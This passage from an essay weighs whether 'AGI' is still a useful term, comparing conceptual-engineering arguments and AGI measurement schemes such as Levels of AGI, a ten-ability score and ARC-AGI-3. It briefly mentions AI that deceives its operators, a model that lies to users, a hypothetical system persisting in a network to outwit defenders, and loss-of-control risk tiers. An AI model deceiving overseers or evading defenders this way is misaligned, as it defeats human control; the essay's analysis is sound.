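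Differences between definitions of AGI can matter more as AI gets closer to meeting them. Similarly, a driver going from New York to California, about 2,900 miles away, doesn't need to choose between San Francisco and San Jose for most of the trip, because the two cities are only about 50 miles apart. In the last 50 miles, the choice matters as much as the remaining distance. Suppose AI meets one person's definition of AGI in 2022, a second person's in 2026 and a third person's in 2040. In 2005, all three could have correctly said that AGI was at least 17 years away. At the end of 2026, two would say it has arrived and the third would say it is 14 years away, even though none of them has changed definition.

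Irving's explanation is a good answer to anyone who thinks the quarrels of 2025 and 2026 prove that "AGI" never meant anything. If the concept were incoherent, people should have been just as confused by it in 2005. But ambiguity can also grow for reasons unrelated to how close AGI is, because far more people use the word now and some of them gain by stretching it. One could test the two explanations by looking at people who published a definition long ago. Irving's explanation fits if they have kept their definitions and now disagree about whether AGI is here, but if they have quietly changed them, the meaning has drifted.

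Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, also thinks the ambiguity grew because AI came close to what people had been calling AGI. Her conclusion can be right alongside Irving's, though it looks like the opposite. Irving concludes that the concept still picks out a real region. Toner's point is about communication. The region's name can't direct someone who is already inside it, just as "Head for the Bay Area" doesn't help a driver in Oakland.

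The two views conflict only over whether to keep using the term. Toner's case for dropping "AGI" assumes that it is mainly useful for giving directions, as a place name can be. But people in Oakland still say "the Bay Area" when they discuss rents or train lines, and safety researchers could likewise use "AGI" for a range of systems and the problems they share. They would have to stop using it to talk about when AGI will arrive, though, which is how most people use the term.

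Irving's comparison also assumes that the definitions lie fairly close together. Everyone agrees that the cities of the Bay Area do, but jagged AI might meet one definition of AGI decades before another. If so, AGI would be too spread out to be a useful destination, even for people still far from it.

### Adapting a concept that used to work

If the concept of AGI was sound and AI has caught up with it, revising it is a different task from fixing a concept that was always bad. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, call the first task adaptation and the second amelioration. In adaptation, a new technology produces cases that a previously adequate set of concepts can't handle, and people alter the concepts so that they still serve their purpose. Amelioration improves a deficient concept by some moral or theoretical standard.

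Hopster and Löhr's clearest example of what they call a conceptual gap is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, doctors could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, although they showed no significant brain activity. Nobody knew whether to call these patients dead or alive, so doctors and families didn't know whether surgeons could take their organs for transplant, or whether switching off the machine would be killing them or letting them die. The medical profession filled the gap with a new concept, brain death, and with ethical codes setting out what doctors could do. The older concept of death had not been defective, and nobody had needed the new one before the ventilator.

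Something similar happened with "AGI". Language models didn't fit the contrast between narrow and general AI, because they were general without being very capable, so people began using the terms "general-purpose AI" and "Emerging AGI". Toner is sarcastic about "general-purpose AI", but the doctors also gave the new case its own name and kept the word "death" in use.

Still, the need to adapt concepts doesn't mean we have to keep a particular word. Hopster and Löhr count eliminating a concept as one way to adapt, because they want to preserve what the whole set of concepts does for people. If "AGI" used to direct listeners' attention to far more capable AI, and "superintelligence" now does this better, then switching words is also an adaptation. The concept of brain death succeeded partly because hospitals attached rules to it, whereas no rules specify what to do about an "Emerging AGI".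 Defenders of "AGI" therefore have to explain what the term is still useful for.

### Contested words

One possible reason to keep "AGI" is that it gives people something worth arguing about. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disputes over some words never end but are not therefore pointless. In his example, people who disagree about whether a painting is in oils or tempera agree on what would make it an oil painting, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art probably also disagree about how to use "work of art". Gallie thought that both sides of this second kind of dispute could have respectable arguments and evidence, even though no argument would settle it. "Democracy" was another of his main examples.

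He set five conditions for an essentially contested concept, and "AGI" meets them only in part.

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| It names an achievement that people value. | Partly. Companies present it as an achievement, while many safety researchers regard it as a danger. |
| The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole. | Yes. The parts include breadth, skill, learning and autonomy. |
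| People can reasonably rank the parts differently. | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts economic performance first. |
| It can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. | Yes. |
| Users know that others contest their use, and they defend it. | Often not. |

The fourth condition resembles what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. The Loop's *The open texture of democracy* illustrates it with "vehicle", a word whose boundary stays unsettled because people keep inventing new ways to get around. Nobody defining AGI in 2005 could have foreseen every odd mix of abilities that a language model would have.

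The fifth condition causes the most trouble. Toner complains that people who mean very different things by "AGI" think they are discussing the same thing, so they can't be defending their use against anyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who oppose AGI as a research goal, say much the same in slides presenting their argument. They hold that contested ideas do harm only when people ignore the tensions, and that people talking about AGI do ignore them. A defender of the word can therefore ask speakers to say which sense they mean.

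Cappelen doubts that Gallie identified a real phenomenon. Calling Norway a democracy usually starts no dispute. When a dispute lasts for decades, the question may simply be very hard, the speakers may be talking past each other, or the word may mean nothing. Gallie gives no way to rule these out. Cappelen also asks how to identify the parts of a contested achievement. If the speakers agree on the parts and only rank them differently, they share a concept. If they disagree about the parts, the natural explanation is that they have different concepts and the dispute is verbal. "AGI" looks like the second case, since some people include physical work or consciousness and others don't.

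Experience with another technical word supports him. Oddly Influenced's *Essentially contested concepts* (2025), a post on a software blog, applies Gallie's idea to "Agile", a label for a family of software development methods. When one person says a team is practicing Agile and another says the team has missed the point, the argument quickly reaches a deadlock, in the blogger's experience.

Kazankov (2025) takes a middle position in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, arguing that a word's meaning can be partly settled. Political theorists define democracy in at least six ways, but he thinks they all accept that a system is more democratic, other things being equal, when it lets people influence decisions through fair processes. This agreement partly settles which features count and how heavily, but not how much fairness a country needs to qualify as a democracy.

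Most definitions of AGI also share the core idea that a system comes closer to AGI as it can do more kinds of mental work and do them better. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes these as two continuous scales, generality and capability, and says that any line across them is ultimately arbitrary, though human level is a natural place to draw one. The philosopher Rast's theory of meaning, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, allows for this kind of overlap. It includes a core meaning, the minimum that speakers share, which exists mainly because they need to coordinate their behavior. Cappelen therefore seems too quick to suggest that people with different lists of parts must have different concepts.

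But a shared core meaning is less useful for "AGI" than for "democracy". People can say that one country is more democratic than another without deciding whether either is a democracy. People don't call one model "more AGI" than another. They say that AGI is here or that it isn't, and both claims depend on a cutoff that speakers haven't agreed on.

### Arguing over what a word should mean

Arguing about a cutoff may be more worthwhile than it looks. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that two people can really disagree even when they mean different things by their words, contrary to what philosophers have often assumed. On their view, people sometimes use a word in a certain way to push for a meaning, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. For example, two people may know exactly what an interrogator did to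 a prisoner and still argue about whether it was torture. They may define the word differently, but their disagreement is real, because calling an act "torture" affects how the law treats it and how people judge it morally, so it matters what the word covers.

Ana and Ben, who agreed about everything GPT-6 Astra could do but still argued about whether it was AGI, might be negotiating in this sense. Ben could share Todd's worry that if people hear AGI has arrived and see life go on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never a big deal and stop listening to warnings about more capable systems. Todd wants to keep the word for AI that can do almost everything people can, because such a system would be less like a tool and more like a new supply of workers, or even a new species. Ana could have an equally serious motive. If companies promised precautions for AGI, she may want the word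 to apply now so that the precautions are due.

Cappelen replies that negotiation needs people who are talking to each other and can settle on something. When Joe Biden and Donald Trump each claimed to be saving democracy, they had no shared audience and weren't working toward a joint definition. The same is true of a company executive who announces AGI on stage and a researcher who denies it online. Cappelen adds that some words may carry so much emotional and historical baggage that every attempt to negotiate their meaning fails.

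His best point is that negotiators have to use other words to explain what they care about. To argue that "AGI" should exclude Astra, Ben has to talk about replacing workers and false reassurance. Once he and Ana have that conversation, they may find they can continue without "AGI" and leave their dispute over it unresolved.

Two people who are free to choose their words can drop "AGI" and discuss something more specific, such as whether AI can do an accountant's job. This works less well when a document already contains the term. OpenAI's charter, for example, promises to help a rival that is close to AGI, and anyone who wants to hold the company to that promise has to argue about what "AGI" should mean there.

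### One word for many worries

In 2025, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Several people defended the terms. One argued that a field needs shorthand because nobody will restate a full definition in every article and comment. To this person, "AGI" centrally means "the type of AI that changes everything", which is what safety researchers mostly want to discuss. The same person conceded that the word is probably not useful at present because people use it in so many ways. They had twice tried to write a better definition, but both attempts depended on a theory of which abilities would bring about the change, and other people had different theories.

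A loose term gives people who disagree about how AI will become dangerous a name for their common subject, so they can still read each other's work and support the same research. A precise term would force them to settle their disagreement first. "Transformative AI" avoids the disagreement by naming only the effects of AI. Todd likes that term but notes that it hasn't caught on, and that almost all search traffic is for "AI" and "AGI".

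Cappelen considers a version of this argument in which "democracy" is like a football shirt, which helps supporters find one another even if it expresses no clear thought. He replies that people who have to organize their lives together need shared thoughts and plans, which matching shirts don't supply. He is right about plans, but he undervalues helping people find one another. When AGI was an unpopular research goal in the early 2000s, having a name for it helped scattered researchers form a community. The benefit is smaller today because the companies trying to build AGI and the people trying to stop them both use the term. The term also isn't especially well known. According to Todd, only about 70 percent of people at the biggest AI conference and about 10 percent of the public seemed to know what the letters stood for.

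A general term like "AGI" also covers dangers that nobody has listed yet. Toner names four milestones that people may have in mind when they expect AGI to change everything: AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that could sustain itself without humans, and AI that is conscious. These would matter for very different reasons. For example, self-sustaining AI would no longer need people, and conscious AI might have moral claims on them. Someone who replaced "AGI" with these four milestones would have no name for a fifth discovered later. But "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", which Toner also suggests, is general enough to have the same advantage. And engineers can't work out what to test for from a term that covers every possible danger.

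Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion defends "AGI" as a shortcut to predictions. If general intelligence is a distinct kind of thing, then anyone who found that a system had it could conclude, without checking each job separately, that the system could automate the economy and AI research. The inference works in only one direction, since a system that lacked general intelligence might still transform the economy or kill everyone.

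The contributor compares real and approximate AGI to a mathematical function and the polynomials that approximate it. The exponential function, for instance, equals the infinite sum 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + … When x is 1, the first four terms give 2.67, close to the true value of 2.72. When x is 5, they give 39, but the true value is 148. An AI could similarly match human intelligence on tasks like those it trained on but fall far behind on unfamiliar ones. Asking whether it is "really" AGI then means asking whether the match holds far from the training data, which tests of familiar tasks can't show.

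This defense gives the term a larger role than any of the others, but it also depends on the most disputed assumption, that general intelligence exists. LeCun and others deny this, and the contributor calls the disagreement one of the cruxes of the argument. The person who started the discussion objected more simply that if people want to know whether AI can soon automate research with the resources available, they can ask exactly that.

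### What it would cost to stop

A flawed word may be worth keeping if abandoning it would do more harm than keeping it, as some philosophers have argued about "democracy". Pinder (2025), in *Keep using "democracy" in political theory*, replies to Cappelen with one academic field in mind. A similarly narrow case might apply to "AGI". Researchers can define the term at the start of a paper and correct each other's usage, so it might be worth keeping in the technical literature even if it has become useless in press releases.

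Kazankov argues that the word "democracy" helps citizens recognize pressure on newspapers, weakened courts and harassment of protesters as stages of one process, "democratic backsliding". He cites evidence that people pay more attention to a category when their language has a short label for it. "AGI" may similarly encourage people to see progress in coding, mathematics and planning as parts of a single trend, but this is helpful only if the trend exists. Courts and newspapers work together to keep a government accountable, whereas the jaggedness of AI leaves it uncertain how far different abilities advance together.

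He also warns that abandoning a word differs from never having had it. If a community starts urging people to stop saying "democracy", many will conclude that democracy no longer deserves attention. Similarly, if safety researchers announced that they were giving up "AGI", some legislators and journalists would probably think the experts no longer expected very powerful AI. Researchers could reduce this risk by saying what they still expect. Most of the public doesn't know the term, so the misunderstanding would be mostly among people who follow AI.

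Kazankov also worries that when responsible speakers give up a word, they leave it to demagogues. If careful researchers stopped saying "AGI", companies could go on announcing it with fewer people to contradict them. But researchers can challenge a claim of AGI without using the term themselves. They can ask which tasks the model can do without supervision, and learn more from the answer than from an argument about the term.

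Dropping "AGI" would cause less loss of continuity than dropping "democracy", which appears in constitutions, treaties and centuries of political argument. "AGI" has been in circulation for only about twenty years, and researchers have already used "strong AI", "high-level machine intelligence" and "transformative AI" for neighboring ideas without losing track of the discussion. Cappelen points out that professional communities can change their vocabulary, as social anthropologists did when they mostly stopped calling societies "primitive". Changing the word can also save the concept. One of the defenders on LessWrong, who thinks AGI and superintelligence are still the thresholds that matter most, accepts that the names may have to change if their meanings erode too far. Safety researchers who switched terms would mainly need to explain how the old arguments translate into the new ones. Replacing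 the word in promises and policies that already contain it would be harder.

A replacement term might also become vague. Kazankov expects that demagogues who lost the word "democracy" would start exploiting "self-government" or "people's rule" instead. The same may already be happening to "superintelligence". A LessWrong post about Toner's essay, also titled *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, agrees with Toner about "AGI" but says that "superintelligence" has become too vague as well. The writer thinks existing methods could soon produce superintelligence in fields where a computer can check the answers, even if other fields lag behind. One of Toner's readers complained that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.

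Irving's comparison suggests that any name for a broad region will blur, which would mean the problem isn't specific to "AGI". A field that changed its vocabulary each time this happened would have to keep explaining its terms to newcomers. But a new term that stayed clear for ten years before blurring would still have been worth adopting. The argument is also weak against replacing "AGI" with a description of a particular ability, because such a description doesn't name a region.

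Kazankov accepts that some words should be given up. But when a word covers something other than what its users want to discuss, he would first ask whether they could change its meaning, whether that would be harder than giving it up, and whether the best attempt has already failed. Philosophers and political theorists have been trying to define democracy for a very long time, while researchers only recently began trying to make "AGI" measurable, so it is too early to say that their best attempt has failed.

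## The case for a sharper definition

Some researchers want to keep the word "AGI" and settle disputes over it by stating what a system must do to qualify, how well, and compared with whom. In Carnap's terms, these definitions are explications, and his four criteria are a good way to judge them. Chen (2026) applies the criteria to rival definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

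### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether an explication is right, because the concept it replaces is too inexact for the question to have a clear answer. One can ask only whether the explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than the alternatives.

The first criterion is similarity. People should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. Chen imagines someone who defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 meters. The definition is exact and simple, but nobody would accept it, because it has nothing to do with what people mean by the word.

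Exactness requires rules clear enough to connect the concept with the rest of a science. Physicists did this for temperature when they explained it by the motion of molecules. A concept is fruitful if it supports many general statements. With a fruitful definition of AGI, someone who learned that a system qualified could predict other things about it, such as whether it could run a business unsupervised. Chen points out that only later research can show whether a concept has been fruitful. Simplicity matters least, since Carnap wanted an explication to be only as simple as the other three criteria permit.

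Carnap developed this method while working on probability. He noticed that scholars who attacked one another's definitions were often trying to make different ideas precise. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both, so he kept two concepts and numbered them. "AGI" may need to be split in the same way, since one researcher may want to grade what a system can do while another wants to know how fast it learns.

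Brun argues in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, however, that theorists can defend different definitions without talking past each other if they start from shared uses of the word and can explain why they depart from them. Agreement on a few clear cases may be enough, such as that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not. Someone who defined democracy as government in the people's best interest would have changed the subject, because that definition doesn't require people to have any part in political decisions. With AGI, everyone agrees that a pocket calculator doesn't qualify, but humans are the only widely accepted example of general intelligence, and the best-known proposals all measure machines against them.

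### Levels instead of a finish line

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They argued that a definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it works internally, and should consider both the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them. It shouldn't require physical tasks, but it should require "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It should count what a system could do even if the law or public opinion keeps people from using it. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value, and it should mark stages on the way to AGI.

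An evaluator first decides whether a system is narrow or general, then compares it on each task with adults who have the relevant skill. For English essays, for example, the comparison is only with people fluent in English. The system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
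| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Most earlier definitions fit somewhere on this scale, which makes them easier to compare. Morris and colleagues match many of them to "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional AGI". They also expect a system's skills to develop unevenly. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging overall. The order in which a system gains its skills may matter for safety. Their example is a system that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning.

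Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant. A hospital could own an Expert-level system and use it only as a consultant that doctors call on. Morris and colleagues associate different risks with different levels of autonomy, such as over-reliance when AI is a tool, and misalignment and concentrated power when it is an agent. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI, so a very capable system that people allowed little autonomy might not count.

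The scheme's main weakness is imprecision. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and left open which tasks count, whether any are required, and what share a system must pass, though they expected that share to be very high but below 100 percent. If evaluators agreed on 100 tasks and a model matched the median skilled adult on 60 of them, the model would be Competent if "most" tasks means more than half, but still Emerging if it means 90 percent.

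The grid also treats breadth as all or nothing, although it grades skill at several levels. *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, a compendium of criteria, attributes this criticism to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* gives generality its own graded scale.

Google DeepMind has since moved from levels toward profiles. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would give an AI system private tests of each faculty, have an outside party audit the results, and give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The report would show what percentage of those adults the system outperformed in each faculty, with no overall score. A system below the median in any faculty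 would have a significant weakness, however well it did in the others.

This plan is more exact, but it also changes the human standard. The 2023 scheme compares a machine's performance on a programming task with that of people who can program. If evaluators gave the same task to a representative sample of adults, most of whom can't program, the machine's percentile would jump even though it hadn't improved. Burnell and colleagues reduce this problem by aiming to test basic faculties more than job skills. They also say that good tests barely exist yet for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so much of the profile would be blank for now.

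### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a total score. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include people who disagree sharply about AI, among them Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt.

They build on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of studying which human test scores rise and fall together. From it they take ten abilities and give each one ten points:

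- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

The definition divides each ability into narrower ones and gives sample tasks for them. For instance, a system has to recall the gist of a story to show memory storage, and choose quickly between 5.11 and 5.9 to show speed. People grade the system by hand with the best tests available. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided tying the definition to a fixed set of questions because automatic tests usually cover only part of an ability, and so that evaluators can switch to better tests as they appear.

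GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and nine out of ten for general knowledge. Both models earned zero for storing long-term memories.

This is a large improvement in exactness. Someone who thinks 57 percent is wrong can say which of the ten marks to change. But the marks may not mean the same thing for a machine as they do for a person. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that long experience of testing people doesn't establish that the same items measure the same abilities in AI. For example, a person who can recite a long list after a delay probably remembers other things well too, whereas a machine may just have the list in a file.

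Adding the scores into a total causes a separate problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but their total lets strong parts make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the total for this reason. In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), Reynolds describes a system that scores nine points for speed and none for memory storage, and asks whether something that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

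Systems with the same total score can be dangerous in different ways. Imagine that two systems, P and Q, both have full marks in general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and memory retrieval.

| System | Those six abilities | Storing memories | Hearing | Vision | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Q | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

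P can transcribe a phone call and keep time with music, but it starts each session afresh. Q is deaf, but it can spend weeks inside a company's computer network, learn how the defenders respond and change its methods. Q is therefore the greater concern for long cyberattacks, but the total score doesn't show this. If P also gained full marks for vision and speed, it would reach 90 percent and still have no lasting memory, so the system with the higher score would be the less worrying one for such attacks. P's users could partly compensate by having it keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe workarounds of this kind, such as feeding a model huge amounts of text at once, and think they fail on work that takes days or weeks.

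Using the geometric mean instead would remove one distortion but add another. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would score zero, and so would a later model that had improved at everything except memory storage.

The ten-point ceiling also hides differences between models. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would not raise its mathematics mark above GPT-5's. And because the standard is a well-educated adult, a model that knew more virology than any virologist could get the same mark for general knowledge as one that knew only what students learn at school. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten marks as well as the total, which would distinguish P from Q but wouldn't reveal a model's exceptional knowledge of virology.

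### How fast a system learns

Chollet (2019) thinks both approaches put too much weight on skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a developer can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He therefore measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the practice. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and practice unfamiliar tasks for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up better at them.

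He makes the last of those factors, which he calls generalization difficulty, precise with a ratio:

*difficulty = H(solution | practice solution) / H(solution)*

Here H(solution) is the length of the shortest computer program that handles new cases well enough. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that can produce that solution when given the simplest program that scores perfectly on the practice cases. Suppose the solution is 1,000 bits long. If turning the practice program into the solution takes only 50 more bits, the difficulty is 0.05, because practice supplied nearly all of the solution. If it takes 900 more, the difficulty is 0.9. A system gets more credit for overcoming high difficulty, and less if it needed a lot of built-in knowledge or practice. But no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so researchers need tests that stand in for the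 formula.

Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chollet denies that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule would. Chollet therefore proposes measuring machines over the range of tasks that humans can handle, and treats generality as a matter of degree. He says his definition is not the "one true" definition, only a useful one for building tests, which fits Carnap's view of definitions.

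The tests are the ARC-AGI series. In the first, from 2019, a system gets a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The tasks require no language or schooling, only a basic grasp of objects, numbers and shapes. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private tasks, and by 2024 the best contest entry solved 53.5 percent. A harder version followed in 2025.

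In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) writes that it believes leading models had already been trained on puzzles similar to its own, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one of the foundation's puzzles, Gemini 3 used the series' color numbering, which wasn't in the prompt. The foundation replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions or a stated goal, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

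Scoring depends on the number of moves. If people need 10 moves to finish a level and the AI needs 20, its efficiency is one half, which the foundation squares to get a score of 25 percent. If the AI needs 100 moves, it scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The human standard is roughly the number of moves needed by the middle performer among those who finished the level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. So when the foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

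When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup.

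Models with very different abilities can score about 70 percent. Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model that learns slightly slowly would score 70.3 percent if it finished every level using about 19 percent more moves than the human standard on each. A model that is unable to make progress on many games could get almost the same score by matching the standard on 70 percent of them and completing no levels in the rest.

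Which of Astra's two scores to use is also debatable. For its official ranking, the foundation rejects any "harness" made for the test, meaning software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and the like. In its early trials, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at zero on another, which suggested that the harness's designers had done some of the thinking. But a setup can suit one company's models without containing hints about the games. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

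The choice between the standard and adapted setups should depend on what the evaluator wants to know. The standard setup gives better evidence of how well a model handles something new on its own. Someone estimating what an attacker could do with the model should use the adapted setup, since an attacker will use whatever software works.

Measuring efficiency reveals differences that accuracy misses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)*, a survey of work on the ARC-AGI series, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by counting moves, so it doesn't penalize a model for doing an enormous amount of computation between them.

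Its fruitfulness is less clear. With adapted software, GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on these games, but it scored only 41.4 percent on office workflows. Learning quickly in a small abstract world evidently doesn't guarantee good office work, which most people would expect from a system called AGI. The foundation treats the series as a way to find the remaining gap between AI and people, and expects to need a new version each time the gap moves.

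### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones shows how much depends on the choice of definition by applying several to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim comes from no particular person; Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from arguments common between 2023 and 2025. The study groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and examines who controls each one.

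The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring. The paper says independent raters still need to test the method. The last column below updates the paper's verdicts with results from 2026.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on evidence from 2024–2025 | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks | Yes, on the same condition |
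| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly | Undecided, though 41.4 percent on office workflows counts against it |
| Levels of AGI | No, only "Emerging" | Undecided without an agreed set of tasks |
| Match with human cognitive abilities | No, since GPT-5 scored 57 percent | Undecided until someone regrades newer models |
| Efficiency of learning | No, since the best contest entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 | Depends on the setup, and on whether success at the games is enough |
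| Nothing, because no single definition is possible or desirable | Rejects the question | Rejects the question |

The old conclusion about learning rested on weak evidence even at the time. It was about the leading general systems, but the 24 percent score came from a small model that a team had built for a contest. The leading systems have since scored much higher, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the same ARC Prize figures.

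Aguilera Briones explains well why the claim sounds convincing. People who make it take the phrase "well-educated adult" from the definition based on human abilities, which requires a match across the whole range, but count only the tasks where AI does well. A defender of the claim can answer that the stricter definitions require too much, and that doing most of what an educated adult gets paid for should be enough. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and its supporters should make it openly.

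The update also leaves three of the six verdicts undecided, two of them because nobody has fixed the tasks or repeated the grading. A precise definition settles disputes only while someone keeps applying it, and hand-graded tests of ten abilities are unlikely to change as fast as models now do.

### Starting from the purpose

People can't use Carnap's criteria to choose among these definitions until they say what the concept is for. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do this for the related term "AI safety." They say the concept should explain why the research at the center of the field belongs together and should help reduce the harm that AI causes. They then test three candidate definitions against those purposes: any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, only research on catastrophes from future systems, and a branch of safety engineering.

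They choose the broadest definition of AI safety. Limiting the field to future catastrophes would leave out much of its ordinary technical work, which researchers do on existing models. Limiting it to engineering would leave out theoretical work, such as the study of whether intelligent agents tend to have reasons to seek power. Either limit would also lead people to neglect some projects that reduce harm. They therefore consider research on bias and privacy as much a part of AI safety as research on catastrophe.

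Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second purpose makes their result rather easy to reach. They imagine a field that funds whatever is expected to reduce harm the most, and such a field will do well at reducing harm. Real funders have to guess which work will reduce harm, and a narrower focus might help them guess better. But because Harding and Kirk-Giannini state their purposes, a critic can see where to disagree.

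Definitions of AGI can have different purposes. Aguilera Briones scored them on how well they would settle public claims that AGI has arrived, and says other purposes would call for different weights. For instance, someone who wants a definition to trigger protective measures early should accept some false alarms, while someone settling a contract shouldn't.

Levels of AGI is most useful for deciding how much independence to give a system, because it separates what the system can do from what people let it do. Morris and colleagues also connect the levels to broad types of risk. They expect job losses around the Expert level and place many extreme dangers, such as an AI that deceives its operators, at the top two levels. These connections are conjectures, and Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis, but the connections could help a government decide what to prepare for first.

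The ten scores from Hendrycks and colleagues can help an evaluator notice when a system gains an ability it lacked. Suppose a safety team relies on its model forgetting everything between sessions. The team would want to know as soon as the memory storage score rose above zero, and it couldn't learn that from a change in the total from 57 to 60 percent.

Chollet's measure could help evaluators judge how long a reassuring test result will stay true. If a model can't plan a laboratory procedure today but learns unfamiliar skills from very little practice, someone could soon teach it, so evaluators should repeat the test often. The same failure would stay reassuring for longer if the model learned slowly. Using the measure this way would require results from tasks much closer to laboratory work than ARC's games are.

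None of these definitions covers what a system tends to do with its abilities. Burnell and colleagues treat willingness to take risks and agreement with human values as separate matters that need their own tests. Two models could have identical profiles even if one lied to its users far more often.

Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave particular dangers out of their definition. They give separate names to AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can carry out major cyberattacks, AI that can sustain itself and AI that can do all AI research without people, and they say that such strategically important systems may come before or after AGI. A developer deciding when to guard a model against theft or misuse would therefore need to test for these abilities directly, whatever the model's AGI score.

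## The case for measurable thresholds instead

When developers finish training a model, they have to decide who may use it, how to protect it from theft and how closely to monitor it. People who favor thresholds argue that these decisions depend on what the model can do, and that asking whether it is AGI doesn't help with any of them. If a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, the developers need filters that block such requests. If it can break into computer networks, they may want to offer it only to users they have vetted. If it can do the company's own research, serious risks may arise inside the company before anyone outside has used it. A model could have any one of these abilities without the other two.

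In conceptual engineering terms, this is replacement, but only of "AGI" as a trigger for action. Its supporters can keep using the word elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, begins with the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its risk tiers cover cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### From a path to harm to a safety response

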